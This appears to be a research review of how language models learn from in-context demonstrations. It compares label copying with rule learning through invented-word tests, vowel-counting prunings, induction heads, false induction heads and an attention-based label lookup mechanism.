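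After 50 million tokens of training, about 1.5 million of them from the artificial documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to near zero. By the end, the model wrote the missing form on 99.4% of prompts, compared with 1.3% after training on ordinary text alone. Real passages that defined a term and later used it did not have this effect.

The model didn't need training on missing combinations. In an experiment with the smaller SmolLM2-360M, two models were trained on artificial documents in which every combination to be filled in had already been shown on another word. They wrote the missing form in the test 65% and 77% of the time, nearly as often as two models that had been trained on missing combinations (71% and 84%).

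Yang and colleagues penalised SmolLM2-360M for attending to the closest ending in the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer. The heads almost stopped attending to it, and P(copy) ended at about 0.56, but the model never wrote the correct form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the model tended to develop copying heads again after they were reset and training continued on the same kind of data.

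Yang and colleagues trained small add-on modules for five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the same kinds of artificial document. All five then wrote the missing form at least 91% of the time, but none improved consistently on other tests of combining instructions. OLMo-2-7B's score fell by 17 to 22 points on SCAN, in which a model translates short commands into sequences of actions.

A different kind of training had almost the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues used a language model to turn real documents into exercises that could be answered only from a definition in the exercise. In one, California is renamed "Wisconsin" and the question is what California's new name is. After SmolLM2-1.7B was trained on these exercises, its accuracy with made-up class labels rose by 17.6 points on TREC's question types, 17.2 on DBpedia's encyclopedia topics and 3.7 on Yahoo's question topics.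 It also became better at following exchanged labels on all three datasets. But its P(copy) on the word-ending test didn't change, and it still almost never wrote the missing form.

### Copying errors in vowel counting

In an earlier study, *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) counted copied answers without predicting which one the model would copy. They gave models prompts such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", where each number is the count of vowels in the name, so the correct answer is 3. They classed a wrong answer as a copying error if it matched any answer in the prompt, here 1 or 2.

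Like Rostami's copy rate, this measure needs a baseline. If the possible answers run from 1 to 5 and two of the four wrong ones are already in the prompt, half of random errors would count as copying. The definition works better when there are many possible answers. A model that has seen "cat → cats" and then gives "cats" as the plural of "dog" has almost certainly copied. Ali and colleagues found that most errors by three small models were copying errors on tasks such as forming plurals and converting letters to lower case.

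They then looked for the neurons (individual units inside a layer) responsible. Using the vowel task, they estimated how much each neuron shifted probability between the correct answer and the answers in the prompt. They switched off the highest-scoring 1% to 10% of neurons in one layer and tested the model on other tasks. The table shows accuracy with one demonstration.

| Task and model | Original | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
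|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, GPT2-Small | 6% | 19% | 8% |
| Antonyms, OPT-350M | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Antonyms, Bloom-560M | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Upper case, GPT2-Small | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| Upper case, OPT-350M | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| Upper case, Bloom-560M | 76% | 81% | 76% |

Switching off the selected neurons helped in every case, and usually much more than switching off random ones. On the upper-case task, the benefit shrank as prompts grew longer, and no model gained more than five points with four demonstrations. GPT2-Small still gained 14 points on antonyms with four demonstrations.

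Suppressing copying improved answers in the earlier study but not in Yang and colleagues' study, probably because the models in the earlier study already knew capital letters and many antonyms, so weakening a competing answer was enough. A model that has never learned to combine two invented endings has no correct answer to replace the copied one.

### Rules and similar examples

Psychologists have long distinguished two ways of classifying something new. A person can apply a rule based on one feature, or can compare the new thing with remembered examples on all its features. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this with prompts about coloured shapes and nonsense labels:

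| | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | hib | hib |
| Blue | ? | fep |

Colour predicts every label in the prompt, so a blue triangle is a "fep" under the colour rule. A model that compares the triangle with the examples should answer "fep" about half the time and "hib" the other half, because the triangle is equally similar to a "fep" example of the same colour and a "hib" example of the same shape.

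The design comes from Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They call it partial exposure, because the learner has seen triangles, but only red ones. They compare it with a version that has no triangles at all. With only a red square and a blue square to learn from, both the rule and similarity give "fep". Adding the red triangle changes nothing for the rule but creates a tie for similarity. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how much the learner relies on similar examples:

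reliance on examples = accuracy without the red triangle − accuracy with it

A perfect rule-follower would score 0, and a learner that relied only on similarity would score about 50 points.

Dasgupta and colleagues also tried this with film reviews, using a small network that they trained from scratch on labelled examples. The label was the sentiment, and the irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". For example, the network might learn from positive reviews without that word and negative reviews both with and without it, and then be tested on a positive review that contains it. The network was right 84% of the time if it had never seen "film" in training, but only 30.1% if it had seen the word with the other sentiment. The examples containing "film" had therefore taught it to treat the word as a sign of the wrong label.

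That network learned by changing its weights, whereas Chan and colleagues put the examples in the prompt of a language model with 70 billion weights, repeating each one six times in random order. They also ran a control that contained only the red triangle and the blue square. Colour and shape predicted the labels equally well in the control, so the model's answers showed any preference it already had, and it preferred colour. When all three kinds of example were present, the model chose the rule's answer more often than in the control, whether the rule was colour or shape.

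Majority-label copying can't explain the increase, because the rule's answer is the rarer label. In the prompt above, "hib" appears twice as often as "fep". But the model followed the rule only part of the time. A model with 7 billion weights followed it less often than the largest one, and a model with 1 billion weights behaved almost exactly as expected from pure comparison with the examples.

These prompts contain both possible answers, so the model only has to choose between them. Yang and colleagues' test is harder because the model has to produce a form it has never seen. As in that study, Chan and colleagues' small networks, trained from scratch, compared examples by default when the information was in the prompt, and switched to rules after training on sequences that required them. They followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in their weights. That contrast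 doesn't hold for language models in general, since *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that large models sometimes generalised better from a prompt than from further training.

### Wrong answers that aren't copies, and right answers without rules

Models can fail to follow a rule for reasons unrelated to copying. One of Yang and colleagues' versions used real noun endings from Southern Quechua, a language of the Andes. When hyphens separated the endings, the strongest models ranked the correct form first at least 83% of the time. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often joins part of the word to its ending, most models scored 10% or less, and even Qwen3-8B scored only 42%. The rule was the same in both spellings, so the models' trouble came from how the text was divided into tokens.

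In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) describe another task whose answer doesn't appear in any demonstration. Each demonstration lists random words and then repeats the word in a certain position, and the model has to do the same with a new list. With lists of four words, Llama-3.1-8B was right 99% of the time when the rule was to repeat the last word but only 40% when it was to repeat the second, though both rules are equally simple to state. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorising nor executing an exact procedure, and that it depends on the details of the task. A test with only one kind of rule could therefore make the same model look like a good or bad learner, depending on the rule.

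A correct answer doesn't prove that a model applied the definitions either, because the model could have used an analogy between complete forms. In the "wug" example, changing "small one" to "small many" replaces -um with -nak. Making the same replacement in "zud-or-um", the form for "big one", gives the right pair of endings. Yang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they removed the lines that define single endings and left only the complete forms, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-7B did much worse, although the analogy was still available.

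Analogy can be hard to tell from rule-following even in ordinary English. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-J would turn invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". For adjectives ending in "-able", which nearly always take "-ity", a program that used rules and one that compared words with known examples predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For those ending in "-ous", where usage varies, the best example-based program matched 70% of its choices and the best rule-based one 66%. The result shows that rule-like answers can come from comparing examples, but it isn't evidence of copying demonstrations, because these examples came from GPT-J's training data, not the prompt. The 2025 paper *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* adds that people often depart from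 strict rules too, and that a model that fails a test of such rules is not necessarily just imitating.

### From invented words to sentiment and topics

Artificial tasks make the prediction clear, but they remove most of what a model would normally use to classify a review or a news story. Experiments with SmolLM2-1.7B give direct evidence that the results don't carry over well. The definition exercises made the model much better at using made-up topic labels but left its word endings as bad as before. The artificial documents had fixed the word endings, but they lowered the model's accuracy with exchanged labels by 3.2 points on film reviews and 1.5 points on news topics. If one general tendency to copy caused both kinds of error, reducing it should have helped with both.

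Qwen3-8B, an even clearer case, wrote the missing word form on 93% of the word-ending prompts, but in Liu's experiments it never preferred "dog" to "cat" after eight demonstrations labelled "cat". Liu's prompts gave it no reason to expect any other label, whereas the word-ending prompts define every part of the answer. A model with a low P(copy) may therefore still follow a one-sided set of labels.

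Invented or unusual words may also change how much a model copies. Niu and colleagues found that models repeated random sequences of tokens less reliably when the tokens were rare. Common labels such as "positive" might be easier to copy than a made-up ending, so a test with invented words could underestimate copying in ordinary classification.

The same test is hard to build with real labels, because a model may have already learned the missing one. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025), a version of Llama3 8B answered TREC questions with considerable accuracy although none of the four demonstrations had the correct label. But the researchers had trained it on that dataset, so it could have learned all six labels then. In one prompt, Niu and colleagues swap the capitals of Canada and Germany, state that Canada's is now Berlin, and ask for Germany's. The right answer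 is Ottawa, which isn't in the prompt, while copying gives Berlin. This test also requires outside knowledge, so an error could mean that the model hadn't learned Canada's capital.

Copying also occurs in longer reasoning, where it is harder to identify. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that models shown a solved maths problem sometimes transfer its steps or even its conclusion to a new problem with similar wording. In its main example, the solved problem splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem is about numbers made from the same digits that are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. The paper presents this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is correct if each digit appears once. The digits add up to 36, so divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ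 by 22. They can't differ by 22, because the smaller sum would then be 7, and four different digits from this set add up to at least 10. The model may well have copied the step, but it would have written the same thing if it had worked it out.

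## What do the model's internal computations show about copying?

A model that copies the label of a similar review usually gives the same answer as one that has learned what the labels mean, but the two might reach it through different internal steps. Researchers can look for those steps in models with public weights. To look for them, Liu patched attention outputs between balanced and one-label prompts, and Yang and colleagues blocked attention to particular words in an invented language.

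Both studies focused on attention because only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A token's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value is the information it contributes.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that one kind of head might be responsible for most in-context learning. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If the text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head finds the earlier "cat", attends to the word after it and makes "sat" more likely:

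A B … A → B

This copying takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before it. The second, the induction head, attends to a token whose record matches the current word and raises the probability that the model predicts that token next.

This kind of literal matching can't classify a film review. In a prompt where every label follows "Sentiment:", a head that matched only the preceding token would attend equally to all the labels, so it would favour the most common one, which is majority-label copying.

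To pick the right label, an attention head needs to match lines that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found a head that does this in a model with 13 billion weights. Their prompt had lines such as "June grape: 1" and "July bird: 0", where the number showed which of four kinds the line belonged to, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the end of a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind, compared with roughly 25% expected if the kind of line made no difference. The same head also repeated random sequences word for word, so a single head can do both literal copying and matching by category.

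Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is quite different from labelling a new input.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task, and adding this summary to a prompt without demonstrations can make a model do the task. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads reduced it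 much more.

So literal copying does not drive few-shot accuracy in these models. Matching by category still might, because Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by how they handled repeated random tokens. They also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

### False induction heads

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the attention heads that make a model follow wrong labels. They rotated the labels in 14 classification datasets so that each class always had another class's label. In GPT-J, answers read out at an early layer had similar accuracy with correct and rotated labels. On nearly all the datasets, the two accuracies diverged at about layer 14, and from there accuracy with rotated labels fell.

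They then scored each head by where it directed its attention from the test input:

score = attention to labels of same-class demonstrations − (attention to labels of other-class demonstrations) / (number of labels − 1)

On a two-label task, a head with 60% of its attention on the labels of same-class demonstrations and 20% on the labels of the other demonstrations would score 0.4. In one toy prompt, vegetables had the label "sport" and the test input was "beet". A high-scoring head attended to the "sport" labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

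Switching off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and rotated labels across the 14 datasets, and barely reduced accuracy when the labels were correct. Halawi and colleagues had chosen these heads using only the toy task, so the same heads must affect many tasks.

False induction heads promote the labels of same-class demonstrations, so whether they promote correct or false labels depends on the prompt. A model that had learned the rotated labels from the prompt would also need something like these heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that removing them could damage useful abilities, because related heads help with a cipher task and with addition in base 8. Some of the heads in that study pass on a function instead of a word, such as "add one" when every sum in the prompt is one too large.

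### Label words as anchors

An attention head can find the labels of same-class demonstrations only if each label token contains information about the text before it. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J by preventing label words from attending to the preceding text. Doing so in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but doing so in the last five had almost no effect.

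In the deeper layers, the attention from the end of the prompt to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues call the label words anchors because early layers collect information from the demonstrations at these words, and later layers retrieve it from there. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar three-step process in which the model encodes each text, merges it with its label, then finds the merged representations most similar to the test input and copies them.

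### A lookup table inside the prompt

In November 2026, Gao and Gao traced this process in much more detail in three base models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Here is an invented prompt like theirs:

```
The train was late and the seats were filthy -> bar
We danced on the beach until sunrise -> foo
They lost my luggage and blamed me for it -> bar
My sister baked us a perfect cake -> foo
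The hotel room smelled of damp ->
```

Their main prompts had six or twelve demonstrations, with equally many from each class, so copying the majority label could not work. The models answer in three main steps:

1. Heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the label token that follows it. The token then holds both the label and the class.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the test input.
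3. Heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare this class with the stored ones. They attend mostly to labels with a matching class and copy them.

Gao and Gao tested each step with pairs of prompts that were identical except in one span, such as a single sentence. The rest of the text lined up exactly, so they could use activation patching to measure how much of the difference in the model's output each internal state accounted for.

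They measured the model's preference as a margin:

margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)

The unit is the nat, from "natural logarithm". At 0 nats the two labels are equally likely. At 1 nat the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at 2 nats about 7.4 times.

The table shows how three changes to the prompt shifted the margin in Qwen3-4B. The last two columns show how much of each shift Gao and Gao reproduced by moving only the values or only the keys that eight of the strongest readers use at the label tokens.

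| Change to the prompt | Shift in margin | Values only | Keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" swapped throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced by one from the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| One sentence replaced by one from the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

Replacing a sentence with one from the other class, while keeping the labels the same, lowered the odds of the correct label relative to the other label by a factor of about 18. A replacement from the same class had almost no effect on average. The last two columns show that a label token's keys, which determine where the readers attend, encode the class of the sentence, while its values, which determine what the readers copy, encode the label.

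The +0.08 shift is an average over 168 prompts. Its 95% interval, from −0.07 to +0.23, implies that the shift on a single prompt was typically about 1 nat in either direction. So the particular sentence does seem to matter, although its effects cancel out on average. The result doesn't clearly support Gao and Gao's conclusion that only the class of a demonstration's sentence reaches the answer. The effects would also cancel out if the readers gave extra weight to demonstrations worded like the test input, so the result doesn't rule out some nearest-label copying.

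The other-class effect was always in the same direction, but its size also varied a lot. Replacing one sentence shifted the margin by −0.33 nats in SmolLM3-3B and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B. In a later experiment with different sets of labels, the shifts in the three models ranged from −0.86 to −2.05.

### When the lookup opens and what opposes it

The readers' behaviour resembles a weighted vote among the demonstration labels. If n of the N labels have a matching class, the share of a reader's attention that goes to them is:

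share = nw / (nw + (N − n) + s)

Here w is the weight of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and s is the combined weight of everything else in the prompt. Most of s comes from the first token, where these heads put attention they don't use elsewhere.

For example, suppose 6 of 12 labels match, w is 8 and s is 150. The matching labels get 48/204, or 24%, of the attention, and the non-matching ones get 3%. If s falls to 20, the shares rise to 65% and 8%.

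With the weights fitted separately for each head, the formula came within 10 percentage points of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. But on longer prompts, with 18 demonstrations instead of 12, it overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads.

The models can reduce s using a signal that some label has appeared more than once. In three strong readers, adding this signal made the first token 6 to 38 times less attractive relative to the matching labels. Without a repeated label, one of these readers kept 91% of its attention on the first token and copied almost nothing. The signal is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats. Qwen3-4B did so on 10%.

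A repeated label may be useful evidence that the prompt follows a consistent pattern. Gao and Gao trained small models from scratch on a similar task, and the signal appeared only when the test input's label was unpredictable in prompts without repeats.

The readers favour recent labels, and about two dozen other heads normally cancel that preference by working against the most recent label. Switching these heads off in Qwen3-4B raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. An imperfect balance between the two groups could produce the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, though nobody has checked this in that model.

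### Copying as the last step of learning

The readers copy a label from the demonstrations to the answer. They select the label by matching classes, and the model can get the class that goes with "bar" only from the prompt. The models therefore learn the task from the prompt and apply what they have learned by copying.

Whether a model copies or learns therefore depends partly on the level of description. The same computation can accurately be described as copying a label from a similar demonstration, which is its last step, or as learning that complaints are labelled "bar", which covers the whole process. In terms of weighted voting, the model weights each demonstration's label by similarity to the input, and similarity here mostly means belonging to the same class.

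The same lookup could also produce the wrong answers in one-label prompts, which Gao and Gao did not test. If eight descriptions of cats, all labelled "cat", came before a test input describing a dog, no stored class would match, so n would be 0. With s at 20, their formula suggests that the readers would still put 8/28, or 29%, of their attention on the "cat" labels. A model that distinguishes perfectly between cats and dogs could therefore still copy "cat", because the prompt contains no other label to copy.

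The lookup can't explain every success, because Qwen3-8B can construct a made-up word form that appears nowhere in the prompt. The model must also have some way to combine parts of different demonstrations.

### Labels that already mean something

When the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao ran every prompt twice, once with the usual labels and once with the two labels exchanged. If D is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and M is the part that follows the words' meanings, then:

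margin with usual labels = D + M

margin with exchanged labels = D − M

D is half the sum of the two margins, and M is half their difference. The table shows the results in nats for four Qwen3 base models.

| Weights | Usual labels | Exchanged labels | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
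| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grew with model size, but D grew faster. The smallest model already followed the demonstrations, but the meaning of the words almost exactly cancelled the demonstrations' effect. All four sizes had the same kinds of heads, so the larger models seem to have stronger versions of these heads rather than a new mechanism.

In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-weight model, D and M were both about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, so their ratio hardly changed. The heads that Gao and Gao identified in the base model still accounted for most of D.

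### Separate heads for recognition and learning

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for task recognition and task learning in different attention heads. They use "recognition" to mean identifying which labels are permitted and "learning" to mean choosing the right one. Their sense of "recognition" is narrower than Pan and colleagues' formal condition suggests.

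They scored each head in six models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, by its direct effect on the output. Recognition heads favour the permitted labels as a group over other words, while learning heads favour the correct label over the other permitted ones. Removing the top 3% of each kind from Llama3-8B had different effects:

- **Without the recognition heads**, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it.
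- **Without the learning heads**, most answers were still permitted labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

Two further tests suggest that the learning heads favour the correct label because of the demonstrations, not just because of what the model learned in training. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left nothing to learn, removing these heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, removing the heads did about as much harm as it had with the original labels.

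Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. They seem to lead the model to answer with one of the permitted labels but do little to determine which one, as one would expect of heads that match only the word before a label. Adding the recognition heads' output on prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to about its few-shot level. This agrees with Long and colleagues' finding that much of the few-shot gain comes from giving answers in the right form.

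The results don't fully agree with Gao and Gao's. Their readers choose a label by attending to the demonstration labels, whereas these learning heads attend mostly to the test input. The learning heads may help identify the test input's class, which the readers need before they can find a match. In Qwen3-4B, two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing that class.

*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) found a similar separation in OPT-1.3B, where patching transferred the kind of answer more reliably than a specific answer. When the researchers moved late-layer activations from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports, the output shifted towards foods in every trial. A state from a prompt that linked Tim to basketball changed the answer from "tennis" to "basketball" in only 62% of cases.

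### Distinctions the model already knows

The most important limit on Gao and Gao's account is that the demonstrations taught their models to label only some distinctions. The models could attach new labels to distinctions such as good versus bad experiences, animals versus food, or English versus Spanish. They failed when the label depended on a word's third letter, on whether a count was odd or even, or on rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The models' internal states at the end of the prompt did not clearly represent any of the distinctions they failed on.

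When Gao and Gao manually inserted the missing class information in the odd-or-even task, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The rest of the lookup could evidently use a class that the model had not computed itself. This supports their view that the models can attach labels only to distinctions they already represent, although they describe the evidence as correlational.

In that case, the model learns from the demonstrations which label goes with a class it can already recognise, but not how to recognise a new class. This was also the objection to describing a weighted vote as learning.

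Tasks without a fixed set of labels may involve more than a lookup. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, had models infer an arithmetic operation from solved examples, then made one example follow a different operation. A false example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and one with invented words. When the false example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong in the arithmetic task, the model used the false example's operation 81% of the time.

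The middle layers represented both operations, and the model settled on one only in late layers. Switching off a few heads improved performance by more than 10%. Copying an answer from the prompt can't explain these errors, because the model had to apply the false operation to new numbers. But to apply it, the model may still have relied on selecting one example, much as the readers select a label.

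Gao and Gao's causal evidence also comes from a narrow setting. Their patching experiments used short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, nearly all the experiments had two classes, and the largest model had 8 billion weights. In Qwen3-4B, their final set of 189 heads, out of 1,152, was enough to preserve the margin when they replaced the output of all the others. But they replaced it only at the end of the prompt, so every head still ran normally while the model stored the classes in the label tokens. The test is therefore stronger evidence for their account of how the model reads the table than for their account of how it builds one.
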